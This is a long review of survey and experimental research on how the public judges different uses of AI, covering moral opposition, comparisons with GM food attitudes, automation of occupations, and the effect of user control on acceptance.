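Concern about dishonesty may also explain why people dislike finding AI where they expected a human author. In *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, Kennedy (2025) reports that reactions leaned negative in all seven situations in which people learn that AI played a part in, for example, a speech, song, painting or news article, though many people had no opinion either way. In the list by Eriksson and colleagues, 84% considered it dishonest to use AI to make an online dating profile more attractive. This use got a rating of 3.23 even though only 19% thought it risky.

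### What 91% does and does not explain

The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variance in the average acceptability of the 100 applications. To get this figure, Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation to 99 applications, used it to predict the acceptability of the one left out, and repeated this for every application. This checks whether the equation works on applications it wasn't fitted to.

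The 91.4% figure refers to predictions of each application's average rating. About 70 people rated each application, and averaging their ratings cancels out most individual quirks. The 36.7% figure refers to single ratings, which still include those quirks. Shared perceptions of an application therefore account for roughly 91% of 37%, or about a third, of the variation in individual ratings. A company could use such an equation to guess that the public will object to AI hiring, but the equation would be much less useful for guessing whether a particular applicant will object.

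The figure fell from 91.4% to 69.6% when the equation included only risk and benefit. People who object to a use of AI therefore have reasons beyond a different estimate of its risks and benefits, and promising them more benefit may not be enough to persuade them.

People may also choose objections to fit a dislike they already have, a more awkward problem that affects all evidence for selective concern. Someone who recoils from a robot nanny may tick "risky", "dishonest" and "unnatural" for that reason, and the ticks would then predict the rating perfectly without explaining it. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by splitting the respondents for each application into those who found it acceptable and those who didn't. They calculated the share of ticks in each group and averaged the two, so that an application wouldn't look riskier just because more people opposed it. After this adjustment,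 the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variance in average ratings.

So about half of the predictive power remains after a strict test. If people turn against an application because they think it is risky, the test removes part of that real effect along with the bias, so it is probably too strict. These perceptions probably account for between 46.6% and 91.4% of the acceptability of AI.

In the same comparison, supporters and opponents mostly agreed on which applications were riskier than others (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability more (0.66), but much less on which were more beneficial (0.20). In Gaskell's surveys of biotechnology, too, some people wanted gene therapy despite seeing a risk in it, because they thought it useful. Some opponents might not change their minds whatever the benefit, but they can't be identified from average ratings.

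### Germany and Britain

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements on what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the prospect was positive or negative overall. On a percentage scale with 0% as neutral, the overall rating averaged −19.7%, but it varied widely between statements. People were most positive about AI improving health (+23.8%), talking with old people in care (+18.1%) and helping with their own tasks (+17.6%). They were most negative about criminals misusing AI (−66.1%), AI deciding about people's deaths (−51.4%) and AI supervising private life (−50.6%).

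In the German study, perceived risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the variance in the average overall ratings, with benefit counting for somewhat more than risk. In the American study, they explained less than 70%. The most likely reason is that many of the German statements describe outcomes. "AI improves our health" is good by definition and "AI is misused by criminals" is bad by definition, so people can rate them with almost no opinion about AI. In the American study, Eriksson and colleagues asked about decisions to use AI in some way, which people can also object to as dishonest or unnatural. The American results are therefore the better guide to which uses people will resist.

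The German study is more useful on differences between people. Brauner and colleagues asked how readily each person takes up new technology in general, and compared this with the person's average rating of AI. People who were readier saw more benefit (a correlation of 0.23) and less risk (−0.15), while older people saw more risk. Readiness accounts for about 5% of the differences in perceived benefit and 2% of those in perceived risk (the squares of the correlations), which is too little for a dislike of new technology to be the main reason some Germans view AI more negatively than others.

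British researchers have asked about many of the same uses of AI twice, so their results show how opinion has changed. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) covered more than 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The second survey, published under the same title (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025), covered 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Six of the eight uses in the second survey were also in the first.

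In 2022, people saw more benefit than cause for concern in five of those six uses, with driverless cars the exception. Two years later, they saw more benefit than concern in only three: assessing the risk of cancer from a scan, recognising faces for the police, and judging whether someone will repay a loan. Robots that help in care homes and programs that decide who is eligible for welfare were no longer among them. People's views of the benefits had mostly stayed the same, but their concern had grown.

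Concern that rises for several unrelated uses at once looks like a change in attitude to AI in general. Care robots and welfare software did not change in the same way between 2022 and 2024, but AI in general was constantly in the news. The rise was uneven, though, and the Ada Lovelace Institute singles out welfare eligibility, where the share of people who were concerned rose from 44% to 59%. A worsening attitude to AI in general may have lowered opinion of many uses, while opinion of some fell further for reasons specific to them.

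The facial recognition results show that groups can have different reasons to worry about the same use. Police use of it concerned 39% of the public, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Both groups were also more likely to worry about false accusations. Researchers have found that some of these systems classify white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. Similarly, Tom in the invented table gave hiring software a low rating because he had a bad experience with it. A general dislike of innovation would not explain why these groups are so much warier of this use.

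Publicity did not determine a use's popularity either. Almost everyone had heard of driverless cars (93%) and facial recognition in policing (90%), but driverless cars were the least popular use, while facial recognition was popular on balance. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, and many disliked it once the researchers described it.

Individuals often saw both benefits and risks in the same use. Cancer detection was one of the most popular uses, but 64% worried that doctors would rely on the technology instead of their own judgement. Even for driverless cars, the least popular use, 63% thought better access to transport was a major benefit.

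### When do people prefer a machine?

Most of these surveys ask whether AI should do something, without asking whether a human would do it better. In a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Xin Qin and colleagues combined studies that compared people's reactions to AI and to humans. They argue that people prefer AI when they believe it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task calls for attention to an individual's circumstances. If either condition fails, people tend to prefer the human.

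This fits many of the American results. Few people think a bank clerk could spot fraud in millions of transactions as well as a computer, and the search doesn't need to be personal. Advice about faith or love does, so it fails the second condition even if the machine is very capable. The pattern fits less well at the bottom of the list, since a lack of personal attention isn't why people reject AI control of nuclear bombs. Preferring a human is also a weaker attitude than opposing AI. A patient may prefer a doctor but still accept a program's diagnosis if the alternative is a three-month wait.

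Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and also concluded that attitudes to AI depend heavily on the field where people encounter it. People were more supportive where they thought AI would add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seemed to replace judgement or threaten civil liberties. But the largest group of studies, 99 in all, dealt with AI in general, which makes such differences harder to see. Over a quarter covered the United States, so researchers know much less about which uses people accept elsewhere.

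### Does using AI make people accept it?

If people were merely nervous about AI because it is new, using it should calm them. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI rated its applications as more acceptable. The correlation was 0.22, which means that experience accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in these ratings. For nearly every application, people who had experience of it had a better opinion of it, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for private uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. They also tended to see more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness.

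These correlations don't prove that use causes acceptance. People who already like AI are more likely to try it, and most people who think it's wrong to have a romance with a chatbot won't have had one. Age, education or an interest in gadgets could also lead people both to use AI and to approve of it. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the correlations, since everyone reported their experience first and rated acceptability last. Someone who has just said that they use AI to write personal messages would seem inconsistent if they called it unacceptable a few minutes later.

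Eriksson and colleagues point out that the link between experience and acceptance also holds for organisations' uses of AI, which people often encounter without choosing to. This reply is fair but partial, because one of the two statements used to measure experience was "Organizations in my country do this", which measures how common people believe a practice is. People may accept a practice more because they think it is common, or they may assume it is common because they already accept it.

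People can also use AI reluctantly. In an April 2026 King's College London survey of 2,000 people in the UK, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, but only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in future. So at least 22% would rather avoid AI but don't rule out using it, perhaps because an employer or a bank will leave them little choice. If they do use it, that won't show that they approve of it.

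Changes over time are a better test of whether using AI makes people more accepting of it than comparisons between people, and they offer little support for the idea. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier and more than twice the share in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%.

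Concern about AI is hardest to explain by unfamiliarity among adults under 30, who stand out for how much they use it. Pew Research Center reports that the share of them who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in June 2026. Yam and colleagues found that the share of under-30s who expect AI in medicine to lead to worse health also rose, from 29% to 45% between 2022 and 2026, while people aged 65 and over, three-quarters of whom never use chatbots, became more optimistic.

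This does not show that using AI makes people dislike it, because young adults' prospects changed over the same years. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Experience may well improve people's opinion of the tools they have tried while events worsen their opinion of AI in society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of Americans say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say they hurt it, yet 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and far fewer expect a positive one. To separate the effects of experience and events, researchers would have to give an AI tool to randomly chosen people for some months, withhold it from others, and ask both groups about a range of uses before and after. If the users came to think better only of the tool they had been given, familiarity would be improving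 opinions of particular uses rather than of AI in general.

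## Do opponents of AI share one moral objection to all its uses?

Some opponents of AI say they would still oppose it if it proved safe and useful. If most opponents felt that way about every use, their concern would be hard to call selective. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues, 2026) presents the best evidence for such broad opposition.

*Moralisation* is the process by which people come to treat a preference as a matter of right and wrong. Someone who avoids meat because it is fatty will probably eat it at a friend's dinner, but someone who thinks that killing animals is wrong probably won't, however good the meal. The researchers argue that many opponents of AI similarly think using it is wrong, and so would probably reject it even if it worked well.

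### From headlines to behaviour

The researchers first looked for moral language in 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, taken from a large collection of American texts. Headlines about AI used such language about as much as headlines about GM food and vaccines did. According to another version of the paper, moral language in AI headlines surged after the launch of ChatGPT and DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The surge could reflect alarm at something new, but that was also when illustrators and teachers first had practical grounds for complaint.

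Headlines show how journalists write, which may differ from how the public thinks. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They found that North American stories about AI leaned towards warnings and that negative coverage varied by industry. The moral tone of American headlines may therefore come partly from American journalism.

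In surveys, representative samples of Americans were asked about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. The researchers then looked for three attitudes among the opponents, which match statements psychologists had used earlier to study attitudes to GM food.

| Attitude | What the respondent agrees with |
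|---|---|
| Consequence insensitivity | The practice should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" |
| Quantity insensitivity | Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much |
| Universalism | It would be wrong even in a country where nobody thought so |

Most opponents of AI showed these attitudes. In an early version of the paper, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of opponents of the fourth use, which was probably chatbots. If it was chatbots, the exception was the use people could most easily try for themselves.

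The percentages also limit how common blanket opposition can be. In the sample where only 6% opposed a particular use, at most 6% can have opposed every use on the list. The equivalent limit for Pew's ten uses is 26%, although Pew's respondents could count towards it without saying they were opposed.

The researchers also tested how the answers about different uses were related. A model with a single latent factor, a general tendency to moralise AI, fit the answers best. People who moralised one use tended to moralise the others. The researchers concluded that these judgements reflected a general moral sentiment, not a separate weighing of risks and benefits for each use.

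Finally, they invited people from two of the surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation by which their earlier moralisation score was higher. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.) If someone with an average score used AI ten times, someone one standard deviation higher would use it about six times.

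This is the most persuasive result. People can give a strict answer in a survey without giving anything up, but avoiding AI in the task meant losing a benefit. Scores from up to 19 months earlier still predicted behaviour, which looks more like a lasting conviction than a passing unease about something new.

But people who moralise AI may also trust it less or have less practice with it, and either would reduce their use. The task involved only grading, and a person might think it unfair for a machine to grade someone's work yet have no objection to machines that draw. The reduction was also far from total, whereas someone who sincerely believed that no benefit could justify using AI would not have used it at all.

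### The same statements about GM food

The three statements come from research on *protected values*, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. For example, many people would ban the sale of human organs even if a market would leave people better off on average. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca published a set of statements for detecting such values in 1997.

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) adapted these statements for a survey of Americans in the summer of 2013. Respondents first said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and then whether it should be banned whatever the risks and benefits. The researchers called people who said yes to both "absolutist" opponents. Yoel Inbar also worked on the later AI study.

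Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) were opponents, and 366 of those (71%) were absolutists. This means 46% of the 803 wanted a ban regardless of the consequences. The choice of statement made little difference, because 80% of people gave the same answer to all three statements in the table above.

Absolutists also reported more disgust when they imagined someone eating a modified tomato or apple. They averaged 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. For three of the four foods in the survey, people were more disgusted if the eater didn't know about the modification. Scott and colleagues had not predicted this, and suspect that people were reacting to deception by the seller. If they are right, even this apparently visceral reaction depended partly on how the seller had behaved.

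Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) found even more absolutism in a three-country follow-up, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*. The following figures are shares of all respondents.

| Country | Do not oppose | Oppose, but not absolutely | Oppose absolutely |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin classed 87.4% of opponents in Germany and 93.1% in France as absolutists, who endorse a ban "no matter how great the benefits". But when Gaskell and colleagues offered Europeans five reasons for buying GM food in 2005, at most about 55% in any country rejected all five. Opinion may have hardened since then, and a question about engineering animals invites a stricter answer than one about shopping. Still, the gap suggests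 that many absolutists would accept some benefits if somebody named them.

### Do people believe in a harmless version?

In *No Absolutism Here*, a criticism published in the same issue of the journal, Gray and Schein (2016) argue that people are poor at knowing why they hold an opinion and at predicting how they would react in a very different world. An opponent who thinks that GM food causes cancer has to imagine GM food that causes no harm and does a great deal of good. Gray and Schein think most opponents can't take that possibility seriously, so their answers still reflect the harm they expect.

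They make the point with a parallel question, whether child prostitution should be banned no matter how great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes, because it harms children, but the measure that Scott and colleagues used would classify that answer as insensitive to harm.

Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data and found that absolutists who thought GM food riskier wanted more legal restrictions on it. The link was stronger among absolutists than among other opponents (0.56 compared with 0.41, where 0 would mean no link). People who ignored consequences altogether should not have shown this pattern. Disgust had no clear effect on how many restrictions absolutists wanted once the analysis accounted for perceived risk and anger.

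Part of this criticism does not apply, because a protected value is one that people refuse to trade, and they can refuse while also believing that the practice does great harm. Gray and Schein also overstated the difference between risk and disgust. They calculated that perceived risk accounted for 24 times as much of the variation in support for restrictions as disgust did. But people who feel disgust also tend to see risk, and that calculation attributed nearly all of the shared influence to risk. When the original researchers divided it between the two, risk accounted for about 30% of the variation and disgust for 8%, a ratio of less than four to one.

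The original researchers pointed out that strong conviction can lead people to exaggerate a risk, so the link between risk and restrictions doesn't prove that fear of harm came first. But the doubt about the hypothetical question doesn't depend on fear having come first. If people reject the premise of a question, their answers can't show what they would do if it were true.

Scott and colleagues had tested how firm the absolutists were. In a pilot study with 355 online workers, some participants rated ten arguments for GM food before answering the questions about absolute opposition, and the rest rated them afterwards. One argument was that GM food could prevent blindness in poor countries. Absolutists made up 29% of those who saw the arguments first and 35% of the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but the study was too small to rule out a real fall of around 15 points.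 Inbar and colleagues later reported that opposition did respond to arguments that addressed the moral objection itself, so absolutists are probably more open to persuasion than the name implies.

The problem of belief is at least as serious for AI. A respondent who reads about AI with great benefits and minor risks may wonder who will benefit and who judged the risks minor. Participants in Marris and colleagues' focus groups on GM food distrusted experts who claimed such certainty. Someone who has the same distrust of AI companies might agree to a ban "no matter how great the benefits" because they expect any promise of safety to be false.

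The question also omits some common reasons for objecting. An illustrator may object that a company copied artists' drawings without permission to build its image generator. Telling the illustrator that the generator is safe and useful doesn't address this complaint, so the illustrator can consistently still object, and the survey will record the answer as consequence-insensitive. Asking whether the illustrator would still object if the company offered payment, or used only drawings whose artists had agreed, would be a better test.

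### Firm objections and broad ones

Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% of respondents were absolutely opposed to it. Few of them can have been opposed to fishing in general, since most Americans eat fish. How firmly people object is therefore separate from how many things they object to, and opponents of AI could combine the two in four ways.

| | Objects to some uses of AI | Objects to every use of AI |
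|---|---|---|
| Would accept it if it proved safe and beneficial | Wants driverless cars kept off the road until they crash less often | Wants all AI stopped until governments can control it |
| Would object regardless | Thinks that only a human should hear a confession | Thinks that machines should never do the work of a mind |

Someone opposes AI as such only if they object to all its uses. A person can object to a machine hearing confessions, whatever the benefits, and still accept other uses of AI. Evidence that people would object regardless of the consequences therefore doesn't by itself contradict the claim that they object to particular uses.

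Moral judgments can be as selective as practical ones. The moral framework in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) predicted individuals' judgments of applications the researchers had not used to build it. If moral judgment of AI were uniform, the framework would have had no differences to predict.

The evidence for the right-hand column is the single factor, since people who moralise one use of AI tend to moralise others. In the rating model, this is a person effect, which can exist alongside large use effects. Suppose hostility to AI follows a bell curve, and people oppose a use when their hostility exceeds a threshold for that use. To match the study's figures, the threshold would be 0.15 standard deviations above average for the use that 44% opposed and 1.55 for the use that 6% opposed. A single trait would then determine who objected to each use, but the sevenfold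 difference in opposition would come from the uses themselves.

The factor could have several origins, including an objection to the companies that supply the technology. People now use generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech, for art, chatbots, legal tools and companions. The same companies often supply the underlying systems, which they build from other people's writing and pictures. A single objection to these companies would give a person reason to condemn all four uses. If the same person had no complaint about AI that forecasts the weather or reads scans, the objection would be to a group of products rather than to AI in general.

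Some of the pattern may also come from the questionnaire. Respondents who see the same strict statements about one use after another can fall into a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, as may have happened with the statements about vaccines and GM food. But this habit could hardly explain the results of the grading task, so at least part of the factor must be a real attitude.

Like Livingston's index of aversion to AI, a factor built only from questions about AI doesn't measure how people feel about new technology in general. But the surveys also covered other technologies, so the researchers could check whether people who moralise AI also moralise those.

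### Reasons or rationalisations?

When the researchers asked opponents why they objected to AI, even those with a moral objection usually gave practical reasons. The early version of the paper concluded that moral attitudes come first and that people find reasons later. Inzlicht still defends this interpretation and gives the example of a colleague who refuses to use AI because it wastes water. When the colleague learns that the amount is small, the complaint becomes that AI makes mistakes. After learning that it makes fewer than before, the colleague says that the struggle of doing one's own work is what matters.

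The colleague may be rationalising, but people with several genuine reasons behave in the same way. Someone who refuses a job because of the pay, the commute and the manager will naturally mention the commute next if offered a higher salary. Changing the subject is suspicious only if the person never concedes anything. A colleague who accepts that the water use is small, and then objects a little less strongly, is reasoning rather than rationalising.

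Practical and moral reasons also overlap. Someone who says "AI companions exploit lonely people" is both describing a harm and condemning it. A coder sorting such answers into practical and moral ones will often have to choose arbitrarily. Gray and Schein's general view of morality is that people condemn what they perceive as harmful, whether or not the harm is real. On that view, we should expect moral opponents to use practical language, and their doing so is no sign that their real motive is something else.

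The surveys can't show whether people's moral attitudes or their reasons came first, since they measured both together. The grading task shows that moralisation came before a person's use of AI, but not that it came before their reasons for opposing it. The latest version of the paper is more careful on this point than the early one. Its summary says that moralisers typically used pragmatic language, and no longer says that intuition came first.

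Researchers use the statements to test whether any benefit would change opponents' minds, but they don't test whether any risk would change supporters' minds. A person who enjoys using a chatbot has a motive to believe that its water use is trivial and its errors are rare. If researchers also asked supporters whether AI should be allowed however great the harm, they could learn whether opponents are unusually stubborn or whether people with strong views on either side are equally so.

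Researchers would settle more of the dispute if they removed an opponent's stated concerns one at a time, using real systems or binding guarantees rather than imaginary ones. Opposition that never changed would fit Inzlicht's account, while a small drop as each concern was removed would show that the concerns were partly causing the opposition.

### What happens when AI does the job better

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked people to imagine that one of these concerns had been resolved. Their October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, is summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating a sample of them. Participants first considered AI as it was, then imagined AI that did the job better than people and at a lower cost.

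The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. The improvements therefore removed the resistance to automating four in ten of the occupations that people had at first wanted to protect. Opinion changed most readily on jobs such as clerk, data entry keyer and transportation planner.

In a smaller group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, better performance made no difference. These occupations scored high on Friis and Riley's scale for *moral repugnance*, the feeling that using AI in a particular role is inherently wrong whatever the benefits. In their results, most of the resistance was about performance and a limited part was about principle.

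Even people who objected to AI on principle objected only to some uses. Those who would not accept an AI priest, however capable, were willing to let AI do data entry. Pew's respondents made a similar distinction between religious advice and weather forecasting.

The 42% of occupations that still lacked support should not all count as cases of principled objection. A better and cheaper machine is a greater threat to the people who do the job, and respondents may have wanted to protect those workers' wages. They may also have doubted that such a machine would ever exist. Friis and Riley list fraud examiners among the occupations where AI is capable but people find its use repugnant, yet most of Pew's respondents wanted AI to help search for financial crimes, perhaps because they want the software to assist examiners but not replace them.

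The rise from 30% to 58% also calls for caution, because the same people rated each occupation twice. They could see what the researchers had changed, and some may have raised their ratings because that seemed expected. Still, the rise shows that many people can imagine a much better AI and answer accordingly, which weakens the objection that nobody takes such questions seriously.

These findings are compatible with the claim that most opponents of AI are insensitive to its consequences, because one team counted opponents and the other counted occupations. Suppose 45% of people support automating a certain job, another 20% would support it if AI did the job better, and 35% never would. Nearly two-thirds of the initial opponents (35 out of 55) would then oppose automation however well AI did the job, so researchers who study opponents would report that most of them ignore the benefits. But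 better AI would raise support to 65%, so researchers who count the occupations that a majority would automate would include this one.

The example also shows why the share of opponents who are immovable is a poor guide to how a whole society will react, which also depends on how many opponents there are. If only 6% of people oppose a use, 94% do not object, even if none of the opponents will ever change their minds.

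### Is it reasonable to moralise AI?

A moral objection may be sincere and widespread without being justified. In June 2026, Inzlicht introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* by calling AI a "normal technology" and writing that people hold strong opinions about it that they "sometimes refuse to interrogate". The title goes further than the research, which measured how much people used AI, not how willing they were to discuss it. A person can refuse to use a chatbot and still read about AI, write to a senator or sit on a committee that regulates it.

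Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (August 2026) considers *deontological* objections to AI, which rest on duties or prohibitions that hold whatever the consequences. Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that such an objection could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people moralise things. Introducing the essay, Inzlicht stresses that the people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud. The survey percentages support him for the uses studied, since none was opposed by more than 44% of people.

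Refusing to weigh an act's benefits makes sense when the act itself is wrong, as punishing an innocent person is. Most people would reject a proposal to convict innocent defendants to deter crime without asking how much crime it would prevent.

A refusal of this kind is much harder to defend for everything called AI, because the name covers so many different acts. Someone would have to point to a wrong present in all of them. Copying artists' work without consent is a wrong in some image generators, and deceiving lonely people is a wrong in some chatbots, but neither is present in a program that learns to predict rain from weather records or in software that looks for tumours. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that developers will build something that kills everyone. That is a reason to stop work on the most powerful systems, but it depends entirely on consequences.

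Few opponents of AI seem to believe that machines should never do any mental work. A person could hold that view, but it would also rule out pocket calculators, which few opponents have asked people to give up.

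## Does having control make people more willing to accept AI?

People can object to having no control over AI as well as to what it does. A driver who relies on a navigation app may still resent a car that brakes by itself and has no setting to turn this off. If such objections are common, people should accept AI more readily when they can choose it, adjust it, refuse it or switch it off. Having these options should matter little to someone who dislikes new technology in general, because the technology is still new.

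### Risks that people choose

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. On this view, a skier is not being inconsistent in campaigning against a power station that is far less likely than skiing to kill anyone.

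The ratio has not held up well. Starr inferred what people find acceptable from existing death rates, which assumes that people knew the risks and could have changed them. It is also hard to say which risks are voluntary, since someone who drives to work because there is no bus has little choice. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions behind them. A fatal skiing accident usually kills one person, while a disaster at a power station could kill many, so people may fear the power station for that reason and not because they had no say in it.

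In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to separate these qualities by asking members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as how voluntary the risk is and how much personal skill can control it. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, who put the 30 risks in much the same order. The table gives some of their average ratings. The first four columns run from 1 to 7, and in the last, 20 means twice as risky as 10.

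| | Involuntary | Controllable | Old and familiar | Dreaded | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Pesticides | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 31 |
| Surgery | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 45 |
| Vaccinations | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Handguns | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 77 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 56 |

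Ratings on several of the nine scales rise and fall together, so two dimensions summarise most of them. *Dread* combines gut fear with the chance that an accident will be fatal or will kill many people at once. *Uncertainty* describes risks that are new, slow to take effect and poorly understood by the people who face them. Nuclear power and vaccines both score above average on the uncertainty scales, but on dread nuclear power has the highest rating of all 30 items and vaccines are slightly below average. In 1978 involuntary risks were mostly also rated as uncertain, but by 2013 lack of choice and lack of control had become more closely connected with dread.

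People's dread of a risk had little to do with how new it was. Across the 30 items, dread had a correlation of 0.70 with lack of control but only 0.19 with newness. But newer risks were much more likely to be involuntary (a correlation of 0.71). Someone who objects to involuntary risks will therefore often object to new technologies, and may look averse to innovation even if novelty doesn't bother them.

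These correlations compare hazards rather than people, and the hazards come from the original 1978 list, which includes nothing as new as AI. Control doesn't make a hazard seem safe, since people rated handguns as fairly controllable but also as the greatest risk.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked how much safer each item would have to be before its risk was acceptable. If Starr was right, people should have demanded the largest improvements in risks they had not chosen. Instead, they wanted skiing, the most voluntary activity on the list, to be 7 to 12 times safer, and thought pesticides were already about safe enough. This result doesn't support Starr, but it is fragile, because there were only 75 participants and they agreed little with each other on this question.

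### Adjusting an algorithm

Researchers can run experiments that change only how much control people have. In the best-known example, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied why people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer their own judgement, even when it is worse.

In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers truthfully said was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. (A student at the 60th percentile did better than 60% of test-takers.) Some participants had to choose between the model's forecasts, unchanged, and their own. Others could choose the model's forecasts and make limited changes to them. A second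 experiment, with 816 people online, varied how large the changes could be.

| What people could change | Chose the model: laboratory | Chose the model: online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

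People seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecasts than about how much say they had. Almost as many chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10, though a change of 2 can hardly correct a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. If people had wanted control only to improve the forecasts, they should have cared much more about the size of the limit. Most didn't use the full change they were allowed, and those with a limit of 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.3 on average.

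In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people a method for their first ten forecasts, then let them choose one for the next ten. Of those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use its forecasts unchanged. Having had control apparently made some people more willing to give it up. But part of the gap may have another cause, because the people required to use the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round and so didn't learn how poor their own forecasts were.

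People also prefer to have control when the forecasts come from another person. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, some could use a previous participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Being allowed to make small adjustments raised the share who used the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%. So people disliked being bound by someone else's judgement about as much as they disliked being bound by a model, and with no control, more of them chose the model. The other person had no expertise, so this is a poor test of whether people prefer machines to professionals.

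Between a quarter and a third of participants refused to use the model even when they could adjust it. Participants were also only guessing test scores, so nobody's health, job or loan application was at stake. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that trust in AI varies across systems, individuals and contexts. If so, letting people make a small adjustment may not have as large an effect on their willingness to use a medical program or a chatbot.

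### A human in the loop

Most people who encounter AI in a hospital or in policing can't adjust it, though a professional sometimes can. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, tested how much this matters to the public in a survey of 1,008 US adults in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Each person read four descriptions of an AI system and rated their support for it from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly varied where the system worked (cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation), how accurate it was, who regulated it and how much it did without a human. They varied these features independently so they could estimate the effect of each one.

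Full autonomy with no human oversight lowered support by 0.13 points on a five-point scale compared with human control. Support for a system that could switch between human and machine control differed from support for human control by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. People therefore preferred this shared control to full autonomy, but only by about 0.15 points. Raising the system's accuracy from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39 points, more than twice as much.

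Estimates by Kreps and colleagues support their claim that people are more willing to use mixed systems than fully autonomous ones, but not their claim that people also prefer mixed systems to fully human ones. All four features together explained about 2% of the differences in individual ratings of support, so whether a human shares the decisions can't be the main thing dividing supporters of AI from opponents. That percentage would probably have been larger if the study had included uses as unpopular as sentencing criminals.

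In their second experiment, Kreps and colleagues found that people's preference for human judgement also depends on how the AI is used. Support for AI that moderates social media was about nine percentage points lower when it replaced human judgement than when it assisted it. Surprisingly, support for armed drones was higher when AI replaced human judgement. The researchers suggest that respondents may not have known that a human still has to authorise a drone strike.

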